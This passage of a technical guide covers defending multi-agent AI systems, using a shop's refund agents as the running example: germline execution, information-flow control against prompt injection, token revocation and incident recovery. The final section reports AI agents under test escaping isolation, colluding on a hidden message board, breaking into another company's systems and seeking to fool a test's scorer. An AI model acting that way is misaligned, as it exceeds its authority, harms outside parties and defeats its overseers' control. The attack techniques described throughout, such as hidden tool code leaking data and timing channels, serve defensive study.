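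4. The copy has no network access, so it passes its request to the broker. The broker sends the request to the service, returns the reply, and then ends the copy and any programs it started.
5. The broker forks another copy to serve the agent and gives it both documents. If this copy tries to contact the service, the broker compares the request with the one it has already sent. If they match, the copy gets the recorded reply. If they differ, it gets an empty placeholder, and the broker logs the mismatch. Neither request reaches the service.
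6. This copy returns its result to the agent, and the broker ends it too.

Any hidden code still runs in both copies, but it can't send the salary sheet to the service because the only copy with the sheet can't reach the service.

Some legitimate tools need to keep data between calls, such as a login session. They can store it with the broker, which labels it and gives it only to later copies of the tool that are allowed to receive it. A tool that keeps such data only in its own memory will lose it.

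The broker makes a copy for every group of listed destinations, including those the tool may not contact. Making copies only when the tool asks to contact a destination would save work, but a copy with the salary sheet could then leak a secret through its choice of whether to ask. In a test with a 64-bit secret, making copies on demand leaked all 64 bits, one per call, while making them all in advance leaked none.

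### Results and cost

Yichiet and colleagues compared germline execution with weaker combinations of defences, using 51 attacks with three trials each.

| Defence | Attack runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 (74.5%) |
| Signature check and labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with file and network limits | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
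| Germline execution with one copy that receives everything | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

With a fresh process, the remaining leaks came from calls that mixed data with different labels. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and counted a leak only if they found a marker in plain text or in one of several common encodings. However, they also proved that, under their assumptions, what a destination receives can't depend on the contents of an item it isn't allowed to see, regardless of encoding.

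Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool. The copies run one after another, so a call that needs several takes longer. One that needed three took 97 milliseconds, compared with 103 for a restart. In a normal session of 33 calls, 31 needed one copy and the other two needed two. Four official MCP servers ran without code changes and gave the same output as before in 780 calls, apart from the time reported by a clock tool.

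Germline execution can stop a leak without revealing that the tool is malicious. When the hidden routine tries to carry the salary sheet between calls, the later copy does not have the sheet, so its request looks normal. The broker can log a mismatch only when a call uses more than one copy. It logged 12 mismatches in the 153 attack runs and none in the legitimate runs. As a result, the shop could use a malicious tool for months without an alarm.

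### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on correct labels. If someone labels the salary sheet as a financial document, the broker will send it to the text-recognition service. The guarantee also treats function names, arguments and file names as public, so if the sub-agent types a customer's address into a search argument instead of passing it as a labelled item, every copy receives the address and can send it out.

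The kernel and the broker must also work correctly. The broker handles all the data and sends every request, so it is part of the trusted computing base. The core of the prototype is 999 lines of code, which is at least short enough to review.

The proof does not cover timing. Two copies that run at the same time could use a covert timing channel, and the researchers measured one at 38 to 48 bits per second. Running the copies one after another cut this to at most 0.61 bits per second. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so sending it would take roughly a minute and a half at the lower rate, compared with just over a second at the higher one.

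The broker can't fork a tool that runs on another company's server, so it must treat each reply from such a tool as if it might contain anything the tool was ever allowed to see. This is safe but restrictive. In one test, it blocked all three public posts from a harmless remote tool, while ordinary labelling blocked one.

### Labelling data as it moves through the agent

Germline execution controls what a tool can send, but the agent may see both documents and could itself pass on the salary sheet if it followed a prompt injection. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling the data the agent reads and checking the labels before each tool call.

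Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system of this kind called FIDES. One label records who may read the data, and another records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the stricter label applies. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

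{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A single untrusted source also makes the whole summary untrusted. FIDES can then block data from going to a destination unless everyone there is allowed to read it, and block any action with serious consequences that untrusted data influenced.

If FIDES applied these rules without exception, the shop couldn't handle complaints. The customer's message is untrusted, so once the sub-agent had read it, FIDES would refuse any refund. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. A separate model with no tools can read the text and answer a narrow question, such as whether the customer reports a late delivery. The shop can accept a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit of information. A hostile message could still make the answer wrong, but it couldn't supply a new bank account number.

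CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. A model writes the plan as a program before it sees any tool output, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a typical plan for the AgentDojo benchmark has about 52 lines and five tool calls, while a version adapted for operating a desktop computer has about 213 lines and 41 calls.

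The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. The tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, required adding this information to every tool description. A refund on a known order suits this kind of planning better than the open-ended complaint about several wrong deliveries.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. In its example, a public bug report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post them as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but marks everything that follows as private, so it blocks the public comment.

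The software treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If the shop forgot to label its order database, FIDES would let customers' addresses go to any permitted destination. Microsoft is asking users whether the default should be stricter. Until the default changes, an assessor should look for unlabelled tools first.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. An ordinary agent without label checks let 152 attacks succeed. Adding the checks reduced that number to zero, but the agent also completed far fewer legitimate tasks in three of the four categories. FIDES recovered some of that loss by hiding untrusted text.

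| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks failed because they told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. Other failures happened because the model was confused about variables, and a stronger model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

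More recent systems have also lost many tasks to label checks. In *SPA* (2026), turning the checks on cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%, usually because a plan used untrusted output in a call that required trusted data. Only four attacks had succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded in 949 runs with them. These results give little idea of how well the checks would stop a new attack, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and date from 2024, and *APPA* (2026) reports that leading models now resist them without any defence.

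*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system with an adapted version of CaMeL, a competing system. SecureClaw completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks and CaMeL completed 29, but four of 629 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw and none succeeded against CaMeL. CaMeL might have completed more tasks in its designers' own set-up.

*APPA* describes a system that helps an agent recover and continue its task after an action is refused. In one set of tests, the system completed 69% to 77% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36% to 45% for one configuration of FIDES. Other FIDES policies might do better.

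Label tracking also costs money, because it usually requires extra calls to a model. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies label tracking to agents that use a web browser, estimates that a task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with current models, about twice as much as without label tracking.

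How a company divides work among its agents affects these losses. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) modelled different arrangements and found that restrictive labels spread less when there are more agents, and that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce the number of blocked tasks. This supports the shop's decision to keep payments away from the sub-agent that reads customers' messages. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. The maximum number of pairs that can exchange data rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20.

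### Combining the approaches, and what they leave open

FIDES and CaMeL can give a reply the wrong label if a tool secretly stores data from earlier calls. Yichiet and colleagues showed this with a tool that received a private email in one call and returned its text in the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply as public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, although it refused to send the original email. The attack worked only because the researchers had declared that the tool had no side effects, and CaMeL doesn't verify such declarations. Germline execution would help because the broker keeps the label on anything a tool stores. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares CaMeL with a formally verified design and reports further gaps in CaMeL's defences.

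An agent's choice of action can also reveal information. If the sub-agent contacts an outside fraud checker only about customers with earlier disputed payments, each request reveals that the customer has had one, even if the request contains only an order number. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would block too much legitimate work, because the agent could hardly contact anyone after reading confidential data.

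| Attempted harm | Germline execution | FIDES and CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden code keeps a salary sheet and sends it in a later call | Prevents it | Can miss it |
| Hidden code adds a salary sheet to a request in the same call | Prevents it | Can miss it |
| A prompt injection tells the agent to send the salary sheet to the service | Doesn't address it | Block it if the labels and rules are correct |
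| Hidden code sends a harmful command to a permitted service | Doesn't address it | Don't address it |

The last row matters most for payments. A command to cancel order 81 contains only information the order system is allowed to receive, so germline execution would deliver it. FIDES and CaMeL can refuse an action that untrusted text has influenced, but they check before the tool runs, and hidden code inside the tool can send its command after the check.

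A model can also make a bad decision using only trusted data. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model judged a transaction suspicious because of its large amount, without reading the untrusted description, and FIDES allowed the change. The payment system still has to check every refund request against the sub-agent's grant, even if all the data in it is correctly labelled.

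## Revoking a compromised sub-agent's authority

Even a narrow grant may have to end early. Suppose the investigating sub-agent has a one-hour token for reading orders, and after 20 minutes a monitor reports that the sub-agent is copying customer records. Unless the token is revoked, the order database will keep accepting it for another 40 minutes. Revocation ends a credential's validity before its stated expiry, but it works only if every service that accepts the credential is informed in time.

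### Four ways to end a token's validity

The simplest method is to issue short-lived tokens and let them expire. Each service checks the signature and expiry time itself, so the issuer doesn't have to notify anyone. Alternatively, the issuer can publish a list of revoked tokens, which services download at intervals. A service can also check a token with the issuer every time an agent uses it, or the issuer can send a notice to all the services when it revokes a token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) are standards for sending such notices.

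| Method | When a service stops accepting the token | Load | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | At the stated time | Issuing replacement tokens | Existing tokens work until they expire, then all agents stop |
| Published list | At the next download | One download per service per interval | The service has an old list and must decide how old is too old |
| Check on every use | At the next call | One request per call | The service must refuse the call or accept it unchecked |
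| Push notice | When the notice arrives | Almost none until a revocation | The service keeps accepting the token, perhaps without knowing that it missed a notice |

If 100 sub-agents each make five calls a second, checking every call with the issuer sends it 500 requests a second. If ten services instead download a revocation list once a minute, the issuer handles ten downloads a minute, however many calls the agents make.

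*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) recommends that a service refuse an action by default when it can't complete a check. The paper allows exceptions where refusing would do more harm than continuing, such as emergency access, provided designers justify each one in advance. A payment system that can't complete a check on a refund, for example, should refuse it, because a refund can wait ten minutes.

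Missed push notices are harder to handle because nothing visibly fails. The issuer can number its notices and send a message at regular intervals even when nothing has changed. A service that detects a gap in the numbers, or receives nothing for a while, can then download the full list.

Even a check on every call can come too late. The payment system might confirm that a token is valid, then send the money just as the issuer revokes the token. Bucci and colleagues describe this race between a request and its revocation as unavoidable. The payment system can narrow the window by checking immediately before it sends the money instead of when the request arrives.

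### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a compromised sub-agent can still use its token at a particular service. If the service checks for revocation, the window is:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time for the change to reach the service

The token's remaining life is an upper limit, since the token expires anyway. If the service doesn't check for revocation, the sub-agent has the whole of that remaining life. The number of calls it can make is then:

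calls = calls per second × exposure window

The following examples assume five calls a second, a compromise that begins just after the token is issued, and negligible network delays.

| Arrangement | Longest window | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no revocation check | 3,600 seconds | 18,000 |
| Five-minute token, no revocation check | 300 seconds | 1,500 |
| Check on every call, alarm after ten seconds, a person decides in two minutes | 130 seconds | 650 |
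| List downloaded every minute, alarm after ten seconds, automatic decision | 70 seconds | 350 |
| Check on every call, alarm after ten seconds, automatic decision | 10 seconds | 50 |

Shortening one part of the window helps little if another part is long. If every call is checked for revocation but a person takes two minutes to decide to revoke, the sub-agent can make more calls than it could with an automatic decision and a revocation list that is up to a minute old. And if nobody looks at the alarm for an hour, a one-hour token will expire before anyone revokes it, so checking every call makes no difference.

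The two figures for expiry also assume that the sub-agent can't renew its token. Many systems renew short-lived tokens automatically, which could let a compromised sub-agent keep working indefinitely. Suppose the alarm goes off after ten seconds and the issuer immediately stops renewals. The sub-agent may have renewed its five-minute token a moment earlier, so it can work for up to 310 seconds in total and make 1,550 calls. The shop should block renewals before it revokes existing tokens, because otherwise the sub-agent could obtain a new token between the two steps.

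### Limiting the number of calls

A token can also expire after a fixed number of calls, as *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes. The agent then has to ask the issuer for a new token, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent's authority. With a limit of 50 calls, a compromised agent can make at most 50 calls with that token after the revocation, however fast it makes them.

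Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, simulated this method and three others in three situations. In the first, a single fast agent updated sales records. In the second, ten slower agents worked in a chain of payment delegations. In the third, five agents suddenly became much more active, and falling trust scores triggered the revocation. The table gives the average number of unauthorised calls.

| Method | Fast agent | Payment chain | Sudden burst |
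|---|---|---|---|
| Push notice | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Checks at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Limit on calls | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The call limit did far better than the other methods for the fast agent. In the payment chain, where agents acted only about once every two time steps, the call limit did slightly worse than expiry, and push notices did best. During the burst, agents that checked every ten steps stopped sooner than agents that waited for a push notice.

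These figures come from formulas that Parakhin built into the simulation, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't measure any real system. Some of the gaps depend on the chosen settings. Tokens in the burst test lasted 3,000 steps but the test ran for only 300, so no token could expire. For the fast agent, push notices took five steps to arrive, while the calculation for periodic checks assumed a network delay of only one step.

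A call limit has drawbacks too. An agent limited to 50 calls per token needs a new token for 2% of its calls, and a limit of ten raises this to 10%. Each agent in the simulation kept its own count, which a compromised agent could ignore, so in practice the services would need a shared counter, like the one for budgets. Parakhin also acknowledges that an attacker could use the 50 allowed calls for the most harmful actions.

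### Is expiry enough?

For the first version of the Agent Identity Protocol, Prakash chose tokens that expire in less than an hour over a revocation service. A token for a temporary sub-agent typically lasts minutes. With expiry alone, no one has to distribute a revocation list, services cannot miss a revocation notice, and they can verify a token without contacting a server. Systems with higher security needs can add a revocation list.

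At five calls a second, a compromised sub-agent can make almost 18,000 calls with a token that lasts just under an hour. The harm depends on what those calls can do. If the token allows one refund of $120 and the payment system enforces that limit, the calls produce only one refund. If the token lets the investigating sub-agent read any order, they could expose the data of almost 18,000 customers. Expiry alone is therefore reasonable for the refund token but not for broad access to customer data.

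Much shorter token lifetimes reduce the exposure but make agents depend on the issuer being available, which expiry was supposed to avoid. A one-minute token limits the sub-agent to 300 calls, but every agent has to reach the issuer once a minute, and an outage of a few minutes would stop all of them.

Tokens also tend to outlast their tasks. If the refund takes two minutes, a one-hour token remains usable for another 58 minutes. Bucci and colleagues call the use of valid credentials after their purpose has ended "ghost execution", and argue that authority must end when the reason for it does, even if it also has a time limit. The shop can revoke the token as soon as the refund is complete, without waiting for signs of an attack.

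Many agents don't have expiring tokens. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. With a credential broker, the shop can cut off one sub-agent's access to a fixed key without replacing the key that other agents need.

### Cascading revocation

The investigating sub-agent may have delegated part of its authority, for example to one helper that tracks parcels and another that reads delivery receipts. Cascading revocation ends every grant derived from the revoked one, so both helpers also lose their access. Without it, an attacker who expected to be caught could delegate authority to a new helper and keep acting through that helper after the sub-agent's own access was revoked.

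If each token carries its whole delegation chain, as in the Agent Identity Protocol, a service can reject any token whose chain contains a revoked grant. The issuer only has to announce that grant's identifier, so this works even if the sub-agent narrowed the tokens offline and the issuer has no list of the helpers. With OAuth token exchange, the authorization server can look up the derived tokens in its own records.

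Either way, every service must receive the announcement and apply it. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, which describes revocation across chains of tokens narrowed offline as "largely unsolved".

Revocation is also harder when another company runs the agents. If the parcel tracker belongs to the delivery company and has delegated work to another of that company's agents, the shop can block both agents from its own services but can't switch them off elsewhere. The shop therefore needs the delivery company to agree to act on the shop's revocations within a set time.

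### A sub-agent with two grants

Two agents can delegate to the same sub-agent, so delegations don't always form a tree. Suppose the refund orchestrator and a supplier-payments orchestrator both use the same fraud checker, which uses an address service. If the shop withdraws the refund orchestrator's grant and the revocation simply cascades to everything downstream, the fraud checker and the address service lose their authority too. Supplier payments then stop, although nobody withdrew the supplier-payments orchestrator's grant.

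Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single link instead. Their rule is that an agent stays authorised as long as at least one valid path of grants connects it to a trusted starting point. If *G* is the network of grants and *e* is the withdrawn link, the agents that lose their authority are:

lost(*e*) = reachable(*G*) − reachable(*G* without *e*)

The minus sign removes one set of agents from another. Before the withdrawal, the two orchestrators, the fraud checker and the address service are all reachable. They remain reachable afterwards because the supplier-payments orchestrator also has a grant to the fraud checker, so no agent loses all its authority. Without that grant, both the fraud checker and the address service would lose all authority.

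The calculation has to be separate for each permission. The fraud checker is allowed to read customer orders only because of the refund grant, and supplier invoices only because of the other grant. When the refund grant ends, the fraud checker must lose access to the orders but can still read the invoices.

#### The tests

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and repeated each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had grants from several others. They then simulated withdrawing individual links:

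| Method | Links withdrawn from an agent that had another valid grant | Withdrawals that should affect agents at another company |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | Kept the agent in 320 of 320 cases | Correct in 880 of 880 |
| Cascade through the whole tree | Kept the agent in 0 of 320 | Reaches them, but may remove too many |
| Cascade within one company | Not reported separately | Missed at least one agent in 880 of 880 |

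VERA's perfect scores are true by definition, because Liu and colleagues use its rule to decide which answers are correct. Their finding that shared agents were common in these workflows is more useful, although they chose the workflows themselves. The method is also fast. For a network of 2,000 agents, it took about 2 milliseconds to find which agents lose authority and about half a second to check the signed proof. A service does this once per revocation, not on every call.

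VERA doesn't deliver the revocation to services, so the exposure window still applies. It also treats grants as alternatives, so if a payment needs approval from two managers and one approval is lost, VERA's rule would wrongly keep the authority in place.

#### When the shared agent is the compromised one

Preserving the fraud checker's access is right if the shop has lost confidence in the refund orchestrator. But if the fraud checker itself is compromised, the attacker could continue through the supplier grant, so the shop has to withdraw every grant to the fraud checker, including those from other companies, and block its key. Liu and colleagues also consider revoking a whole agent appropriate after a key compromise.

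The software has to process these withdrawals together. The fraud checker is authorised through both the refund link and the supplier link, so removing only one of them leaves it authorised. A program that calculates the effect of each removal separately on the original network and combines the results will report that no agent loses authority. With both links gone, the fraud checker and the address service should both lose it. In tests on random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 group withdrawals.

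### What keeps running after revocation

Revoking a token stops services from accepting it, but work that the sub-agent has already started may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker picks up a message that was already in a queue and completes the action.

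| What survives | Example | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A child agent | A helper continues with its own token | Revoke derived grants and end its process |
| An open session | The order database checked the token only at login | Close the session, or check the token on every request |
| A copied secret | The attacker has the database password | Replace the password |
| A queued action | A refund is due to go out overnight | Check the grant again just before payment |
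| A retry | A program repeats a refund after losing the confirmation | Check the grant again and return the earlier result if there is one |
| A loaded tool | A tool is in memory although its signer is no longer trusted | Unload it and restart the process |
| Data already read | The model has 50 customer records in its context | End the session and block outgoing connections |

Cancelling the task isn't enough because cancellation in both MCP and A2A is a request that the receiver may not be able to carry out. Zhu and Wang also cite tests of agent frameworks in which work continued after a cancellation or a timeout.

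A runtime usually checks a tool's signature only when it loads the tool, so tools that are already loaded are easy to miss. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that a runtime should remove a revoked signer's tools the next time it checks an action, instead of letting them finish, but lists this as an open problem. Until runtimes support it, the shop can record which running processes loaded which signer's tools, and restart the affected processes when a signer is revoked.

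Revoking a credential also doesn't remove what the agent has already read with it, as Parakhin points out.

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for establishing that the old authority has no remaining effect:

1. The issuer marks the grant as closed and stops issuing anything under it.
2. Each service sets up a "fence", a check at the point where an action takes effect, which refuses anything that depends on the closed grant.
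3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence was in place and what is still pending.
4. A coordinator matches messages sent between services with messages received. Otherwise, two services could each truthfully report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them.
5. If a shared agent has another valid grant, the software explicitly moves its continuing work to that grant. Work that depended on the closed grant can't continue merely because the same agent is doing it.

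The result is "quiescent" if all the evidence shows that the old grant can cause no further actions, "not quiescent" if something is still active, and "indeterminate" if evidence is still missing, no matter how long the wait has been.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, a late action went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that closed the grant without a fence. Both runs that also had a fence blocked it. The tests were small and used no outside services. The procedure requires every service to provide a fence and a report, but an outside company's service may offer neither. For such a service, the shop can use short-lived tokens, though these won't stop an action the service has already accepted.

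### False revocations and deliberate disruption

Fast automatic revocation also takes authority away quickly when an alarm is false. At the 100 false alarms a day in the earlier monitoring example, the disruption depends on what each alarm revokes. If each revokes the token for one refund, 100 customers a day wait longer. If each revokes the orchestrator's grant for ten minutes, the outages could add up to almost 17 hours a day.

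An attacker could cause such alarms on purpose. For example, a customer's message might tell the sub-agent to try a decoy password. If the sub-agent complies, it should lose its token, but the attacker shouldn't be able to stop everyone else's refunds with one message. Automatic revocation should therefore apply only to that job, unless evidence from several jobs points to a shared cause. A person should approve anything that would stop a whole service, unless there is strong evidence of severe harm, such as a copy of the orchestrator's private key in use elsewhere.

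*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a "suspended" state that is separate from "retired". The shop keeps a suspended sub-agent's records and can restore the sub-agent if the alarm was false. The restored sub-agent gets a new token because an attacker may have copied the old one.

Attackers may also try to issue revocations themselves. VERA accepts a revocation only if the organisation that made the grant has signed it, and its verifier rejected all 500 revocations from other signers. Someone could also hide a shared agent's second grant so that the agent appears to have lost all its authority. To prevent this, the organisation responsible for each agent signs a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted. The verifier rejected all 260 attempts to omit a grant from the list.

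If the shop refuses every call when a check can't be completed, an attacker can stop all payments by overloading the issuer. To reduce this risk, the shop can run several copies of the checking service and let low-risk calls rely on a recent answer for a minute or two. A compromised sub-agent could then keep making those calls for up to a minute or two longer after revocation, so payments and access to large amounts of customer data should still require a fresh check.

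### The revocation drill

An assessor can measure the exposure window by revoking a live test agent. The agent should have the same kinds of tokens as a real sub-agent but use test orders and a test payment account.

1. Give the agent a child agent, an open database session, a delayed refund in the queue and a tool from a test signer. Give a second test agent grants from two orchestrators.
2. Have the test agent and its child send numbered, harmless requests to every service five times a second. The assessor can then time the last successful one to within about 0.2 seconds.
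3. Make the agent use a decoy credential. Record when this happens, when the alarm goes off, when someone or something decides to revoke, and when the issuer acts. Revoke the test signer at the same time.
4. Find the last successful request in each service's own log, not the agent's, after correcting for differences between clocks.
5. Keep watching until the longest token has expired and the delayed refund's time has passed.
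6. Withdraw one of the second agent's two grants and confirm that it loses only the permissions that depended on it. Then withdraw both together and confirm that it loses everything.

The results for the first agent might look like this:

| Service | Expected limit after revocation | Last successful action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system, which checks every call | 1 second | 0.4 seconds | Passed |
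| Order database, which downloads a list every minute | 60 seconds | 58 seconds | Passed |
| Delivery company, which relies on five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 14 minutes | Failed, because the agent renewed its token twice |
| Refund queue | No later refunds | 20 minutes | Failed, because the queue didn't check the grant again |
| Text-recognition service | 5 minutes | No log available | Unknown |

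The assessor should treat "unknown" as a problem to fix, either by getting a log from the service or by routing its traffic through a proxy the shop controls.

The assessor should then repeat the drill with the issuer unreachable, and again with one service offline when the revocation notice goes out. When that service comes back, it should receive the revocation before it accepts another call from the test agent. The assessor should also suspend and restore an agent, since staff who don't trust the restore procedure may hesitate to revoke a real agent's authority.

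## Investigating and recovering after a compromise

Suppose the revocation cuts off all access for the investigating sub-agent that was copying customer records. The shop still doesn't know how the attacker got in, what else the sub-agent did, or whether the same attack would compromise a replacement. Customers are waiting for refunds, so staff will want to restart before they have the answers.

### The order of work

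1. Preserve the logs held outside the agent, such as those of the order database, the payment system, the network proxy and the credential broker. Copy them to storage that no agent can change, and pause any automatic deletion.
2. List every descendant, credential and service that the sub-agent touched or could have touched, and every agent that read its output.
3. Fix the earliest time at which the compromise could have begun.
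4. Treat everything the sub-agent signed or reported since then as unverified.
5. Rebuild the runtime from approved software on a clean host.
6. Replace the secrets.
7. Inspect memory and configuration for anything that could bring the fault back, before the new sub-agent loads them.
8. Reverse the harmful effects, or compensate for those that are irreversible.
9. Notify the people and companies affected.

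The shop collects logs first because rebuilding a machine destroys evidence. It issues new secrets after the rebuild because an attacker who still controls the old runtime could copy them. The old secrets should already have stopped working when the shop cut off access. Notification comes last only because its details depend on the earlier steps, but if the shop finds another company's password among the stolen data, it should call that company at once.

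The list of credentials to replace should include every secret the sub-agent could read, even if no log shows that the secret was used, since many systems don't record file reads. Keys that can issue other credentials are the most urgent to replace. An attacker who has a key that signs tokens can keep making new ones after the old tokens are replaced.

### Fixing the time of compromise in the refund example

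The alarm goes off at 14:20 on Thursday. The order database's log shows the first unusual read at 13:55. But the sub-agent's document tool received an update at 09:00 on Monday, and nobody has ruled out malicious code in it. Until someone does, the shop should assume the compromise began on Monday. At 10,000 jobs a day, about 32,000 jobs may be affected.

The number could fall to one if the tool turns out to be sound and the cause was a hostile message in a single job. That also requires that each job started in a clean sandbox and that this one left nothing in shared memory or files.

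Most of the 32,000 unverified reports are probably correct. A program can compare each reported refund with the payment system's record and the order's price, then pass the mismatches to a person. A match shows that the payment took place as reported, but the shop also has to check the delivery records to find out whether the customer was owed a refund.

Whoever controls a signing key can usually write any date in a signed message, so the date doesn't prove that the message is older than the compromise. The shop should accept a message dated before Monday only if an independent log recorded it before Monday.

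If a refund went to the wrong card, the shop can ask the payment provider to reverse it, but it still has to pay the right customer. It should check the payment system before paying anyone again, in case a refund that was reported as failed actually went through. If an address leaked, the shop can only tell the customer what leaked and warn them about likely fraud.

### Memory and configuration that can bring the fault back

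Because memory and configuration can outlast the sandbox, the organization has to check long-term memory, standing-instruction files, hooks, MCP settings, cached packages, shared folders and queued jobs. If anyone has trained a model on records from the affected period, the organization has to check that model too.

An agent's configuration is easier to restore than its memory, because operators can compare each file with an approved copy and replace any that differ. Memory has no approved version, since the agent is supposed to change it. Operators can instead restore a copy from before the compromise and add back only the later entries they can confirm from another source. Recovery is faster if every entry records which job wrote it and which earlier entries it drew on, because operators can then remove a bad entry along with everything derived from it.

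A compromise through planted text can also begin well before the sub-agent acts on the text. If the sub-agent stored a hostile instruction three weeks ago and first followed it on Thursday, the compromise began three weeks ago, and last week's copy of its memory contains the instruction.

A person, a text search or a model without tools should do the inspecting, since an agent with tools might follow instructions in the text it finds. Before the new sub-agent handles real refunds, the shop should test it with dummy credentials on the inputs that preceded the compromise.

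### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws, and they exceeded their authority while looking for ways to cheat on it. No outside attacker had taken them over. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

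The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date (UTC) | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training used an internal package server, which supplies software to test machines, to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package server | An alert followed on 27 June, but the responders let the test continue |
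| 4 July | Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable | Responders found the compromise on 5 July and rebuilt the server |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nobody |
| 11 July | Agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, then ran commands there | Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents took over more of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
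| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | Both companies |

The start date of the attack depends on which system investigators examine. Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), begins on 9 July because it includes preparations on an outside machine. OpenAI's package server had been compromised since at least 26 June. An investigator who searched back only a week from the 19 July alert would have missed how the attack began.

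#### How many agents took part

Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. OpenAI had meant to keep all of these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

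Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Moving the solutions elsewhere during recovery wouldn't have removed that motive.

#### What widened the damage

The package server did the most to turn separate agents into a group. Many workloads used it, at first with one shared credential, so an agent could leave a file there for others to find. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board, which let agents in other tests use them.

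The Hugging Face programs that process uploaded datasets had access to production secrets. The agents ran code on 41 of these programs, then collected credentials for cloud services, source code, the company's private network and its messaging system. According to the security vendor Anzenna, several clusters (groups of servers) shared one identity with full administrator rights, and the agents used it to gain control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports that the agents had administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after the first command on one Hugging Face program.

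The agents downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to the test. They also opened a proposed change to a private source repository, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face said in its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

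#### Why the first recovery failed

OpenAI completed several of the recovery steps on 5 and 6 July. It took the package server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and removed the shared credential from new workloads. About 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

The rebuild had fixed the server but had not removed the agents' reasons for attacking it. No model had ever solved any of 198 tasks in the 898-task test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings and for communicating through improvised channels. The agents that started the new board used a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. In this case the model was part of the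 approved software, so a clean reinstallation would have brought the fault back.

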